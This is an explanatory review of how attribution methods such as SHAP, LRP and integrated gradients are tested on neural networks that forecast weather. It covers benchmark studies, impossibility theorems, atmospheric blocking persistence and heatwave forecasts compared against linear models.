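A network trained on real weather has no known formula behind it. Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, therefore compared methods by properties that a good explanation ought to have. They used 40 simulations of the years 1920 to 2080 from one climate model and trained two networks, one fully connected and one convolutional, to recognise the decade from a map of annual temperatures. They converted each test result into a skill score:

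skill = (result − result of a random map) / (perfect result − result of a random map)

A score of 1 means the attribution map is perfect, and 0 means it is no better than a random map. The table gives the results for the fully connected network.

| Property | Test | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Add slight noise to the input. The map should barely change. | 0.85–0.93, with little difference between methods |
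| Faithfulness | Overwrite the grid points with the largest contributions. The predicted decade should change quickly. | Up to 0.6 for gradient times input, integrated gradients and basic LRP; up to 0.42 for α1β0; lower for gradients |
| Randomisation | Disturb the network's weights layer by layer. The map should change. | 0.58–0.99, highest for gradients, lowest for α1β0 |
| Complexity | Check whether a few grid points hold most of the contribution. | At most 0.47, slightly better for methods that measure contributions |
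| Localisation | Check whether the largest values lie in a region chosen in advance, here the North Atlantic. | At most 0.33 |

The randomisation test detects maps that depend on the weather and hardly at all on the network. Gradient times input is prone to this problem because it multiplies the gradient by the input anomaly, so a strong anomaly tends to stand out whatever the weights are. A map that highlights the high-pressure system over France on a hot day may get its shape partly from the system itself. Every method in this study depended on the weights to some extent, but the lower scores are a reason to repeat the test whenever a map closely resembles its input.

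No method performed best on every criterion. Bommer and colleagues chose basic LRP for their fully connected network, mainly for its faithfulness, and recommended adding a gradient method, which responds better to changes in the weights. For the convolutional network, composite LRP was the most robust method but was less faithful, although it had been the most accurate on the circles and squares. A ranking from one network and problem may not hold for another, so a heatwave study can't simply adopt the best method from an earlier comparison.

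The choice of attribution method can also change the scientific conclusion. For a map of the year 2068, Deep SHAP and basic LRP gave opposite signs to some areas, including parts of the North Atlantic, where a patch of cooling is a known feature of climate change. They agreed over Australia and much of the Antarctic.

The tests have weaknesses. The localisation test assumes that the network uses the North Atlantic, so a low score could mean that either the map or the assumption is wrong. Higgs and colleagues object to two of the other properties. Near a tipping point, they argue, a small change in the weather can have a large effect, so an accurate explanation should change too. They also object that the faithfulness test creates impossible weather by overwriting single grid points, and the network's response to it may reveal little about how it handles real weather.

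### A benchmark from the equations of a chaotic system

In both artificial benchmarks the true answer is a simple sum over grid points or pixels. Weather also involves interactions, like the one between a high and dry soil, and the benchmark that Higgs and colleagues published in 2026 includes some. It uses the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that Edward Lorenz derived in 1963 from a model of convection:

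dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The products xz and xy are the interactions. The system circles one of two lobes, shaped like a butterfly's wings, and crosses between them at irregular times. A small network trained to forecast the state 0.25 time units ahead explained 99.99% of the variance.

Higgs and colleagues used the equations to calculate the true gradients, which show how a small change in each variable alters the later state. They then put these gradients into the formulas for gradient times input and integrated gradients, so that each kind of attribution had a physical reference. For every method except the α1β0 rule, the sizes of the attributions correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the reference for the same kind of attribution, but only at 0.19 to 0.33 with a reference for another kind. Some disagreements between methods therefore arise because the methods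 correctly measure different quantities.

Their other main result is that the network's explanations matched the physics least inside the lobes, where its forecasts were best. Errors grow slowly there, so a network can have the wrong sensitivities and still forecast well. Between the lobes, small differences decide which way the system goes, and the network's sensitivities were closer to the true ones even though its forecasts were worse. Plain gradients give a network's sensitivities exactly, so any mismatch with the equations is an error in the network. A low forecast error for persistent summer weather would be similarly weak evidence that a network has learned what maintains that weather, though nobody has yet shown good forecasts with wrong sensitivities in an operational weather model.

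### Neighbouring grid points

A high-pressure system covers many grid points, and their values rise and fall together. Suppose that two neighbours, p and q, always have the same value, and that three networks forecast the temperature anomaly in °C as 2p, 2q and p + q. On a day when both values are 2, all three forecast 4 °C. Measured from a baseline of zero, the contributions of p and q are 4 and 0 in the first network, 0 and 4 in the second, and 2 and 2 in the third. Each attribution map is correct for its own network. But all three networks fit such data equally well, however much there is, so the random weights at the start of training may determine which map a researcher gets.

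Real neighbours are never quite identical, so more data can help. Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025) measured how much it helps in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*. They extended the sea temperature benchmark to nine strengths of correlation and four sample sizes, from 1,000 to a million maps, and trained ten networks for each combination, 360 in all. The ten networks in each group differed only in their random starting weights.

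Stronger correlation did not lower the average agreement between the attribution maps and the true contributions. With 1,000 training maps, the average rose at first, probably because smoother input maps made the task easier. But agreement varied far more from case to case, and some attribution maps matched the true contributions less well than any did under weaker correlation. With a million training maps, this spread mostly disappeared.

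The spread could have come from the methods or from the networks. Faithfulness scores did not generally fall as the correlation rose, so Krell and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned different formulas and that the maps described those formulas about as well as they did at lower correlations. This evidence is indirect, because faithfulness scores are imperfect when several grid points act together, but it fits the occlusion result in the original benchmark, where the network's formula also differed from the true one.

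Real extremes provide discouragingly few samples. The observed summers contain about 530 two-week periods, fewer than the smallest sample in this experiment, and a 1,000-year climate simulation contains only about 6,600. This comparison is only rough, because the real tasks may be easier or harder than the artificial one. The benchmark scores also combine all kinds of maps, so they could hide poor results for the hottest few per cent.

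*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, with a computer-checked proof, that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete when correlated inputs let equally good models rely on different inputs. In the example of p and q, a faithful ranking puts p first for the network 2p and q first for the network 2q. A stable ranking is the same for both networks, and a complete one has to put either p or q first. A researcher therefore has to give up one of the three properties, for instance completeness, by accepting a tie between p and q.

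### A limit that applies to a single network

Attribution methods can also fail for reasons other than correlated inputs. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit on methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. For flexible models such as neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at some questions about how the model behaves, such as how it responds to changes near the actual input. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the forecast and the reference forecast, and linear if its attribution for the sum of two models is the sum of their attributions.

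A forecast with one input, the strength a of a high, illustrates why. Compare two made-up networks:

f = 3a

g = 12a − 4.5a²

Both f and g give 0 °C at a = 0 and 6 °C at a = 2, so any complete method assigns a contribution of 6 °C to the high in both cases. But if a rises from 2 to 2.1, f rises by 0.3 °C while g falls by about 0.6 °C. We can't tell from the contribution whether a stronger high would make the forecast hotter or cooler.

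Under the theorem, these methods can fail, but they may still work well on a particular network. The theorem is consistent with the score of 0.8 for integrated gradients on the sea temperatures, because that benchmark tested contributions relative to normal conditions, which the method is designed to estimate. The theorem also doesn't rule out direct experiments. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that once a researcher has defined the question, running the model repeatedly with different inputs can work better than many complex attribution methods. Here that would mean running the forecast again with a slightly stronger high.

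### Do grouping, retraining and comparing methods help?

A common reply to these problems is that researchers can group grid points, average maps over retrained networks and compare several attribution methods.

Grouping p and q solves the example completely, because together they contribute 4 °C in all three networks. Krell and colleagues report that applying SHAP to blocks of grid points instead of single points substantially reduced the variation between maps. The grouped maps show less detail, however, and can depend on the choice of blocks. In earlier work on a network that forecasts coastal fog, Krell and colleagues found that explanations at different scales could describe the network's behaviour in opposite ways.

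Grouping neighbours into blocks also doesn't address correlations over long distances. If the trough west of Iberia and the high over Europe in June 2026 belonged to one wave train, different networks could divide the attribution between them differently. Treating the whole wave train as one group would remove this ambiguity, but the map could no longer show which part of the wave train the forecast depends on.

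Retraining is most useful as a warning that a map may be wrong. In the experiments of Krell and colleagues, the ten networks' maps were generally closer to the truth when they agreed more closely with each other. Researchers can measure this agreement without knowing the right answer, so a study that shows a map from only one network leaves out an easy check. But agreement is weaker evidence when there is little data, because all ten networks may rely on the same accidental feature. Averaging over many networks can mislead in a similar way, since the average for p and q might settle near 2 and 2 even if only p affects the weather.

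Comparing methods can reveal the flaws of one of them, such as the α1β0 rule's loss of signs. But agreement between methods that do nearly the same calculation, such as basic LRP and gradient times input, is weak evidence of accuracy. In the Lorenz-63 benchmark, the methods fell into three families: plain gradients, gradient times input with LRP, and integrated gradients with SHAP. Methods from different families may disagree because they measure different things. SHAP maps also need to be checked for repeatability, since Krell and colleagues had to run the network 10,000 times per map before repeated calculations gave the same result.

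Changing the input and rerunning the network is a more independent check. If a map highlights dry soil over France, a researcher can replace the whole region's soil moisture with values from a wetter day that had similar circulation. If the forecast hardly changes, the map probably overstates how much the network depends on the soil. Replacing values across the whole region keeps the weather more plausible than changing single grid points, and it avoids having to divide the credit among neighbouring points.

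## What makes an Atlantic block last, according to a trained network?

Many highs that begin to block the jet stream fade within a few days. The longer one stays, the more severe the heat, cold or run of storms it can bring. Zhang and colleagues trained a network to forecast, on the first day of a North Atlantic block, whether it would last at least five days. They used SHAP values to find which parts of the weather map the forecasts relied on. They did this first in a simplified simulation with thousands of long blocks, and then in the observed record, which has very few.

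### A simplified winter atmosphere

The simulation uses a model that Marshall and Molteni published in 1993. It divides the air over the Northern Hemisphere into three layers, at 200, 500 and 800 hPa, on a grid of 90 longitudes and 23 latitudes. The model is quasi-geostrophic, which means it assumes that pressure differences and the effect of the Earth's rotation nearly balance. This is a good approximation for large weather systems outside the tropics.

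The model keeps track of each layer's potential vorticity, q. This is a measure of the air's spin that also accounts for vertical stretching, and air keeps its value as it moves unless friction or heating changes it. In each layer,

∂q/∂t + J(ψ, q) = −D + S

Here ψ describes the wind, and J(ψ, q) is the rate at which the wind carries potential vorticity past a point. D combines friction, heat loss and small-scale mixing. S is a constant source that gives the model a realistic average state, based on the winters of 1983–1992.

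The model includes mountains and simulates a permanent winter, but it has no moisture. It therefore leaves out the heat from condensation, which helped strengthen the ridge in the 2021 North American heatwave.

Zhang and colleagues defined blocks by the average 500 hPa height anomaly in a small box between the Faroe Islands and Norway. A new block starts on the day this average first exceeds 100 m. If T(t) is the number of days in a row above the threshold by day t, the network has to estimate

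P( T(t + 4) = 5 | X(t) = x, T(t) = 1 )

where x is the map of geopotential heights on the first day. Of the 88,390 new blocks in the simulation, 21% lasted five days, 10% lasted seven and 4% lasted nine.

### How well the network forecasts persistence

The network has three convolutional layers, followed by a layer of 64 units and two outputs, the probabilities that the block will last or fade. It learned from the 70,635 new blocks in the first million days and was tested on the 17,755 in the last 250,000 days.

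A network that always forecast "fades" would be right 79% of the time without having learned anything. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues repeated the lasting blocks during training until both kinds were equally common. They also judged the network by two measures that such a forecast would fail:

precision = correct forecasts of a lasting block / all forecasts of a lasting block

recall = correct forecasts of a lasting block / all blocks that lasted

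Random guessing at the average rate would score 0.21 on both. The best network had a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.87. (A later passage in the paper swaps the two figures. But the network correctly forecast 3,341 lasting blocks out of roughly 3,800 in the test data, which fits a recall of 0.87.)

Precision stopped improving after the equivalent of about 1,000 winters of training data, while recall kept improving up to about 5,000. Even with all the training data, precision and recall for nine-day blocks were only about 0.35, though that is eight times the average rate.

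### Four regions

Zhang and colleagues calculated SHAP values for the best network and averaged them over the 3,341 correct forecasts of a lasting block. The largest values were upstream of the block, to its west, and the network relied most on the 200 hPa level. They drew rectangles around four regions with high values. The SHAP map shows how much each region contributed but not whether pressure there was high or low, so they determined that from a composite, the average weather map for the same 3,341 days.

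| Region | Height anomaly when blocks last | Suggested role |
|---|---|---|
| Florida and the Gulf of Mexico | High | Far end of a wave train |
| Northeastern North America | Low | Middle of the wave train |
| Iceland | High | Near end of the wave train, and northern centre of the North Atlantic Oscillation |
| North Atlantic | Low | Southern centre of the North Atlantic Oscillation |

The North Atlantic Oscillation is a see-saw in pressure between the area around Iceland and the Atlantic farther south. In its negative phase, pressure is higher than usual in the north and lower than usual in the south, which weakens the westerly winds between them. Earlier research had also found that blocks last longer in this phase.

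The wave train runs from Florida to Iceland, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that its development along the jet helps drive persistent blocks. The high over Florida and the lows to its north strengthen the wind off the US east coast and shift it towards the equator. This changes which storms reach the blocking region.

This is a plausible mechanism, but the SHAP map can't confirm it. The study of wave trains that Zhang and colleagues cite, Michelangeli and Vautard (1998), found that a wave train was necessary for a block to start, but it may not be what maintains the block. The high over Iceland is also right next to the box that defines the block, so it may be part of the blocking high itself. A larger or stronger high would take longer to fall below the threshold, regardless of the wave train.

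### Why the SHAP map is almost entirely positive

Hardly any grid point in the averaged map has a negative value. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the network is well trained and uses only information that improves its forecasts. But the way they chose the days would make the map mostly positive for almost any network.

A forecast counted as "lasts" only if the probability exceeded 50%. SHAP values add up to the difference between the forecast and the average forecast, which Zhang and colleagues put at 21%. On every day in the average, the values therefore had to add up to more than 0.29. (The true figure may be somewhat lower, because training on equal numbers of lasting and fading blocks tends to raise a network's average forecast.)

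Useless information can also look helpful. A hypothetical network might start from a probability of 0.3 and add or subtract 0.15 for each of two patterns, A and B. Pattern A tends to come before lasting blocks, but pattern B did so only by chance in the training data. The forecast exceeds 0.5 only when both patterns favour a lasting block, which gives 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.6. Both patterns therefore contribute +0.15 on every day in the average, and the map makes B look as important as A.

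For blocks that the network correctly predicted would fade, Zhang and colleagues found a similar map with the opposite signs. The same arithmetic explains most of this. To tell A from B, researchers have to check whether, in data the network hasn't seen, each pattern is related to how long blocks last.

### A forecast from two highs

Zhang and colleagues did such a check with logistic regression, a simple statistical model that turns a weighted sum into a probability. They averaged the heights in each of the four rectangles at all three levels, which gave 12 candidate inputs, and tried every combination of up to five. The best model with two inputs has the form

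P(lasts) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁F + b₂I))

where F is the height anomaly over Florida at 200 hPa, I is the anomaly over Iceland at 500 hPa, and the b values are fitted to the data. If one of the two highs is unusually strong, the block has about a 50% chance of lasting. If both are, the chance is close to 100%, but such days are very rare.

This model had a recall of 0.75 and a precision of 0.44, about twice the average rate. The best single input was the height over Florida, thousands of kilometres from the block, and not the height over Iceland. So the Florida high does carry information about how long blocks last, at least in the simple model. (Zhang and colleagues picked the best combinations on the test data, which can flatter the result, but the effect should be small with 17,755 cases.)

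The two-input model is much less precise than the network. For every 100 blocks that last, it catches 75 and gives about 95 false alarms, while the network catches 87 and gives about 37. Adding three more inputs raises precision only to 0.5. The four regions therefore explain fairly well how the network recognises blocks that might last, but not how it rules out so many of the blocks that will fade.

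Zhang and colleagues suggest that the decay of a block may depend on interactions that a weighted sum can't represent, or that the network may use finer details inside and outside the rectangles. Their comparison can't separate these explanations, because the logistic model has both a simpler form and much less information. A small network with only the 12 averages as inputs would test the first explanation, and a linear model with the whole map would test the second. Another useful test would use rectangles drawn from the composite alone, since meteorologists could have found the same regions without a network.

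None of these comparisons would show that the Florida high makes blocks last. To test this, researchers could restart the simple model from the same first days with a weaker high over Florida and count how many blocks still last five days. The simple model runs quickly, so this would take little computing time.

Researchers have already used a simple model in this way to test another proposed mechanism. Several theories from the 1980s hold that smaller travelling weather systems, or eddies, sustain a block. *Evidence against a general positive eddy feedback in atmospheric blocking* (2019) tests this idea with a mechanism-denial study, which removes a process from a model to see whether the event still develops. It uses a two-layer model and 351 simulated blocks that lasted at least ten days. The results count against the feedback as a general rule.

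### From the simple model to observed winters

With the 150 m threshold, ERA5 contains only 273 new blocks in this part of the Atlantic for the winters from 1940 to 2022. Of these, 84 lasted five days and 36 lasted seven. Zhang and colleagues first trained the same kind of network on these blocks alone. They split the blocks into ten groups, tested on each group in turn after training on the other nine, and repeated this with ten sets of random starting weights.

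Zhang and colleagues then tried transfer learning, which means training a network on a large dataset and then adjusting it to a small, related one. They first trained the network on the 70,635 blocks from the simple model, then froze every layer except the last and retrained that layer on ERA5 in smaller steps.

| Blocks lasting at least | Average rate | ERA5 only: precision, recall | Transfer learning: precision, recall |
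|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 0.31 | 0.45, 0.61 | 0.45, 0.82 |
| 7 days | 0.13 | 0.21, 0.48 | 0.22, 0.76 |

For five-day blocks, this means transfer learning would catch about 69 of the 84 lasting blocks instead of 51. A network can always raise its recall by forecasting "lasts" more often, but its precision would then normally fall towards the average rate. Here precision stayed the same, so the improvement is real. The forecasts are still far from reliable, because the network would forecast "lasts" for more than half of the 273 blocks, and most of those forecasts would be wrong.

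These scores are also uncertain because each test group had only about 27 blocks, of which about eight lasted. Zhang and colleagues stopped training at the point where the average test scores were best, which probably makes both methods look slightly better than they are.

Even so, the higher recall is good evidence that the simple model shares some precursors with the real atmosphere. The frozen layers had learned patterns from simulated weather alone, and those patterns helped the network forecast real blocks it had not seen.

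### Does the change in the map reveal an error in the simple model?

Zhang and colleagues compared SHAP maps for the ERA5 blocks before and after they retrained the last layer. The SHAP values for a block add up to the difference between its forecast and the average forecast. Retraining made the values smaller overall, mainly because lasting blocks are more common in ERA5, which brings the average forecast closer to a forecast of "lasts". To remove this effect, the researchers divided each map by its own average.

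The area around the block, Quebec and Atlantic Canada then became relatively more important, while Florida, the North Atlantic, and northeastern and central North America became less important. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the simple model relies too heavily on distant regions. They speculate that this is because the model lacks moisture and small-scale processes, such as the release of heat when rain forms, which can affect a block locally.

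The composites, which don't depend on the network, give this some support. In the simple model, the wave train runs west from the block and then turns south, with a strong high east of Florida. In ERA5, it runs more to the southwest and then west. But most of the ERA5 composite is not statistically significant, so the real wave train's position is uncertain.

The small number of observed blocks could also explain the shift. Distant influences are usually weaker and more variable than conditions next to the block, so a network needs more examples to learn them. The networks trained only on ERA5 produced even more localised maps, and Zhang and colleagues attribute their lack of detail to limited data. The same shortage could have made the retrained network rely more on conditions near the block, even if Florida matters just as much in the real atmosphere.

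Retraining only the last layer adds another difficulty, because the network can reweight the patterns it already detects but can't learn to detect new ones. If real blocks depend on a pattern that the simple model doesn't produce, the retrained network may miss it and rely more on other predictors that still work, such as the height near the block. The two maps also average over partly different blocks, because each includes only the lasting blocks that its own network forecast correctly.

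Researchers could use the simple model to test whether the small sample explains the shift. They could retrain the pre-trained network's last layer on just 273 new blocks from the simple model. If the importance still moved towards the block, the small sample would be enough to explain the shift. If it didn't, the case for an error in the simple model would be stronger. Until someone does this, the shift is a reason to examine the simple model's distant connections, but it doesn't establish that they are too strong.

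### Forecasting the start of a block

It is harder to predict far in advance whether a block will form than whether it will last. Forecasters can often predict blocks several days ahead, but *Large-Ensemble Simulations Reveal Links Between Atmospheric Blocking Frequency and Sea Surface Temperature* (2026) notes that forecast skill falls quickly at longer range, partly because blocks depend on short-lived eddies.

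Nhu and Wang (2023), in *Exploring the Existence of Atmospheric Blocking's Precursor Patterns with Physics-Informed Explainable AI*, looked for precursors of block onset in an even simpler, two-layer atmosphere. Their network predicted from a single map of potential vorticity whether a block would begin a given number of days later. They used 7,079 blocking cases and 66,856 cases without a block. The network's accuracy was 95% one day ahead, 88% at five days and 72% at twelve. The task was easier than a real forecast because the cases without a block came from 120-day periods that contained no blocks, which probably excluded many near misses.

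Nhu and Wang used XGrad-CAM to see what the network relied on. The network's last convolutional layer produces small maps, each showing where a learned pattern occurs. XGrad-CAM weights these maps by their influence on the output, adds them up, and enlarges the result to the size of the input. The final map is coarse and shows only evidence for the forecast.

Nhu and Wang considered the highlighted patterns physically consistent if they met three conditions:

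1. They overlap with the composite for blocks that the network forecast correctly.
2. The composite for blocks that it missed shows no clear pattern.
3. They overlap with the composite for false alarms.

These conditions mostly test whether the attribution map describes the network correctly. If a network forecasts a block whenever it detects a certain pattern, that pattern will appear in the composites for both correct forecasts and false alarms, whether or not it has any physical role. The missed blocks could also have had several different precursors that cancelled out in the average. The accuracy at twelve days is better evidence that precursors exist in the two-layer model. Nhu and Wang hypothesize that they exist and leave causal tests to future work.

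Researchers can also study blocks in a simple enough model directly from its equations, without training a network. *Using Unstable Periodic Orbits to Understand Blocking Behaviour in a Low Order* (2025) does this for a small model of the atmosphere and the land beneath it. An unstable periodic orbit is a repeating sequence of weather states that the model follows for a while before it drifts away. The study identifies three sets of these orbits that correspond to different stages of a block's life, which might help forecast when a block will start or end. It also finds that heat from the land can reinforce a block. Researchers don't yet know whether the approach works in more realistic models.

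Blocks may have no special precursor. *Can a simplified AI model predict atmospheric blocking without seeing them before?* (2026) trained a miniature AI weather model, based on the design of FourCastNet, on weather simulated by a two-layer model. The AI model didn't need examples of blocks to forecast them, because it had learned how the flow behaves in general. According to the study, this suggests that blocks share much of their dynamics with other weather.

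This may partly explain why Zhang and colleagues' network needed thousands of winters. It learned only one fact from each block, whether the block lasted, while a model that forecasts the whole flow can learn from every day. If the same holds in the real atmosphere, explaining blocking may require tracking how ordinary waves and eddies develop over several days, which a SHAP map of the first day can't show.

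## What do explanations of heatwave forecasts add to a linear model?

Attribution maps for heatwave forecasts tend to highlight high pressure over the region and dry soil beneath it. Meteorologists had long known that both matter, and a linear model can pick them out too. Researchers therefore need to compare a network's explanations with those of a linear model trained on the same data before they credit the network with an insight. A group centred on the École Normale Supérieure de Lyon has made this comparison for two-week heatwaves over France.

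### The chance of a heatwave, given today's weather

In *Deep Learning-based Extreme Heatwave Forecast* (2021), Jacques-Dumas, Ragone and colleagues trained a network to give yes-or-no forecasts. Miloshevich, Cozian and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks*, argue that a heatwave forecast should be a probability instead. A photograph either contains a cat or it doesn't, but the atmosphere is chaotic, and similar weather maps can lead to a heatwave on one occasion and not on another. Their network estimates

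q(x) = P( A(t) > a | X(t − τ) = x )

As before, A is the two-week temperature anomaly over France and a is the heatwave threshold, but the inputs x now come from τ days before the two weeks begin. The researchers call q the committor, a term from the theory of random processes for the probability that a system reaches one state before another.

The network learned from 8,000 years of weather simulated by the Planet Simulator (PlaSim), a climate model with simplified physics that runs about 100 times faster than the models used for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's reports. Its sea surface temperatures repeat the same cycle every year. Heatwaves are defined as the hottest 5% of cases, which start at 2.7 °C above normal. The researchers scored the forecasts on a scale where always forecasting a 5% chance of a heatwave gets 0 and perfect forecasts get 1.

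| Inputs | Score at zero lead time |
|---|---|
| Soil moisture over France | 0.18 |
| Z500 over the Northern Hemisphere | 0.26 |
| Both | 0.445 |
| Both, and temperature over France | 0.455 |

The scores for soil moisture and Z500 add up almost exactly to the score for both together, so the two inputs seem to carry largely separate information. The further improvement from adding temperature is within the margin of error. The value of Z500 falls by almost two-thirds as the lead time increases by about eight days, while that of soil moisture hardly changes over a month. At lead times of about four days or more, soil moisture alone gives better forecasts than Z500 alone.

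Leaving out inputs in this way measures how much each one improves the forecast when the network already has the others. This is weaker than a causal relation, which Miloshevich and colleagues suggest the method can be used to estimate. In their experiments, temperature over France, used alone, still had some skill weeks ahead, long after the effect of the atmosphere's starting state should have faded. Temperature added nothing at these lead times once the network also had soil moisture, apparently because it had been a proxy for dry soil. Without soil data, the same experiment would have made temperature look like a slow driver of heatwaves. Soil moisture could likewise be a proxy for something missing from the inputs.

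Training on 100 years of data instead of 7,200 nearly halved the score and also changed which inputs looked useful. With 100 years, the network did better when it received Z500 only for the North Atlantic and Europe, whereas with 7,200 years, adding the rest of the hemisphere improved the score by up to 10%. A network trained on the observed record may therefore miss distant influences because the record is short. This makes it more plausible that a small sample explains the shift towards local conditions that Zhang and colleagues found when they retrained their blocking network on ERA5.

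### What an average map can and cannot show

To see what their network had learned, Miloshevich and colleagues trained a version on Z500 alone and ranked all the simulated summer days by their forecast probability of a heatwave. They then averaged the Z500 maps of the top 0.1%, roughly 600 days. At zero lead time, the forecast probability was above 68% for each of these days.

The average map has a high of 151 m over Europe, a low of 94 m over Greenland and the Arctic, and weaker highs of 40 to 60 m over eastern North America and northern Siberia. The three highs around the hemisphere form a wavenumber-3 pattern. The maps for forecasts 5, 10 and 15 days ahead look similar, though the European high is weaker at first and the pattern changes shape somewhat by day 15. A Rossby wave of this length can be almost stationary, which would keep the European high in place. The researchers suggest that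 the network's skill at long range may depend on the chance that the wave stays in place, but they didn't test this.

Averaging the simulated weather before heatwaves gives much the same pattern without a network. Miloshevich and colleagues acknowledge that their network may have recognised the wave or something else that usually accompanies it.

In *Gaussian Framework and Optimal Projection of Weather Fields*, Mascolo, Lovo and colleagues (2024) give two reasons not to read average maps as guides to prediction. Made-up numbers make both easy to see.

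Suppose the chance of a heatwave depends on the strength of one high. The chance peaks when the high is 4 standard deviations stronger than normal and falls off on either side as a bell curve with a width of 1. Highs that strong hardly ever occur, so most heatwaves follow weaker ones. The average strength before a heatwave is only 2 standard deviations above normal, where the chance of a heatwave is about 14% of its peak. The average map therefore depends on both how likely a state is to lead to a heatwave and how common that state is.

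Suppose the chance of a heatwave depends only on the strength of a high over Europe, but a low over Greenland tends to accompany the high, with a correlation of 0.5. If the high averages 2 standard deviations before heatwaves, the low will average 1. The low will stand out on the map even though it wouldn't improve a forecast that already uses the strength of the high.

Miloshevich and colleagues selected days by their forecast probability instead of by what happened next. This largely avoids the first problem but leaves the second. The Greenland low and the highs over America and Siberia could all appear in their map even if the network didn't use them. The improvement from hemispheric data is better evidence that distant regions matter to the forecast, although it doesn't show that this particular wave is the reason.

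### A linear benchmark

Mascolo and colleagues also propose a simple alternative to the network. They assume that the inputs and the temperature anomaly A jointly follow a Gaussian distribution, the many-variable version of the bell curve. The best forecast of A is then a weighted sum of the inputs,

F = M₁X₁ + M₂X₂ + … 

with an uncertainty σ that is the same every day. The chance of a heatwave follows from F:

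q = ½ erfc( (a − F) / (√2 σ) )

The ½ erfc term gives the share of a bell curve above the threshold. For example, with a threshold of 3.11 °C and an uncertainty of 1.4 °C, the chance of exceeding the threshold is about 1% when F is 0, 21% when F is 2 °C and 47% when F is 3 °C.

The weights M form a map on the same grid as the inputs, so the whole model fits in one picture. Unlike the values in an average map, the weights are fitted together. In the example above, the Greenland low would get no weight, because it doesn't improve the forecast once the model includes the European high.

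With thousands of correlated grid points, many sets of weights fit the data about equally well. The researchers therefore choose the weights that minimise

average of (A − F)² + ε × roughness of M

where ε sets how strongly the calculation penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring points. In the earlier example of two identical neighbours, the penalty selects p + q over 2p and 2q because its weights are the smoothest. This makes the map stable. But its smoothness is the researchers' choice, and readers shouldn't take it for a discovery about the atmosphere.

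The Gaussian assumption also explains why average maps for very extreme events look like stronger copies of the maps for milder ones, a puzzling pattern in heatwave research. Under the assumption, raising the threshold a makes the average map stronger without changing its shape. This held well in the PlaSim data, where even the map for the most extreme 0.04% of cases differed in shape by only 10%, on a measure of alignment, from the map for all warmer-than-normal periods. An average map of record heatwaves may therefore show little beyond the conditions that make any two-week summer period warm.

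Real weather isn't exactly Gaussian, and the average maps calculated by assuming it is differ from the simulated ones by about 20%, with the largest errors in soil moisture. Even so, Mascolo and colleagues report that the linear model was competitive with an ordinary convolutional network on the long simulation and outperformed it on ERA5. They used only Z500 for ERA5, so their evidence about dry soil comes from the simulation. Their conference abstract, *A Gaussian framework for optimal prediction of extreme heat waves* (2024), recommends the linear model as a benchmark for more complex ones. The usual benchmark, the normal frequency of heatwaves, uses no information about the day's weather and is much easier to beat.

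### Four models of the same heatwaves

The most detailed comparison is *Tackling the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-off in a Hierarchy of Machine Learning Models*, which Lovo, Lancelin, Herbert and Bouchet first posted in 2024. They trained four models on the first 800 years of a 1,000-year simulation and kept the last 200 for testing. The models forecast the next two weeks from the current day's Z500 and soil moisture, so the lead time is zero.

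- The linear model is the one that Mascolo and colleagues developed.
- The index network first calculates a single weighted sum, like the linear model. A small neural network then converts this number into a temperature forecast and an uncertainty.
- The scattering network passes the Z500 map through fixed filters and applies a linear model to the results.
- The convolutional network learns its own filters and combines their output through several further layers.

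The main measure of skill is based on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole forecast distribution with the observed temperature:

CRPS = average of ∫ [ P(A ≤ a) − H(a) ]² da

H(a) is 1 if the observed anomaly was at most a, and 0 otherwise. If a forecast names a single temperature with certainty, the score for that forecast is simply the size of its error. The skill is then

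skill = 1 − CRPS of the model / CRPS of a forecast from normal frequencies

so a useless forecast has a skill of 0 and a perfect one has a skill of 1.

| Model | Adjustable values | Skill with 800 years of data | Skill with 80 years of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 27,425 | 0.286 | 0.250 |
| Index network | 55,058 | 0.287 | 0.241 |
| Scattering network | 19,930 | 0.310 | 0.230 |
| Convolutional network | 684,000 | 0.310 | 0.22 |

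With 800 years of data, the linear model achieves about 92% of the convolutional network's skill. The difference of 0.024 is small but real, since skill varied by at most about 0.003 between training runs of either model.

The index network does no better than the linear model. Both reduce the two maps to one number, but the index network also allows a curved relationship between that number and the temperature. This brings no benefit here, so the other networks must do better because they use information that a single weighted sum leaves out.

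With 80 years of data, about the length of ERA5, the order reverses and the linear model is best. The researchers think this is mainly because the networks adjust their weights gradually and can fit accidental features of a small dataset, whereas a computer can calculate the linear model's best weights in one step. When they fitted the scattering network's temperature forecast in one step too, this nonlinear model beat the linear one by a few per cent, even with 80 years of data.

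A yes-or-no target also leaves out how warm each period was, so networks trained only on whether the temperature exceeded the heatwave threshold did worse, even at forecasting whether it would.

### The convolutional network's explanations

The linear model's weights are large and positive for Z500 over western Europe and negative for soil moisture, so a high over the region and dry soil both raise the forecast. The model also has a pattern of positive and negative weights across the North Atlantic, which suggests that the strength or path of the jet stream matters.

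Lovo, Lancelin and colleagues then explained the convolutional network's forecasts with expected gradients, using the training data as references. They examined four of the 100 most extreme heatwaves in the test data. In most of them, the high over France made a large positive contribution to the forecast. Highs in the Atlantic storm track and lows near Iceland and over the Labrador Sea also raised the forecast, while a high off Portugal lowered it. This last result fits other research that links deep lows in that area to heat in western Europe, and a similar low lay west of Iberia in June 2026.

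The linear model's contributions for the same days looked strikingly similar to the network's. Over the whole test period, the two models' maps had an average correlation of 0.84. The high, the dry soil and the activity over the Atlantic were all in the linear model already, so they can't explain why the network does better. A meteorologist could easily take the network's maps alone as evidence that it had learned the physics of heatwaves, and the researchers point out that they would have been satisfied with those maps if they hadn't had the linear model for comparison.

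The high and the dry soil account for most of the skill of every model in the comparison, but nobody needed a convolutional network to find them.

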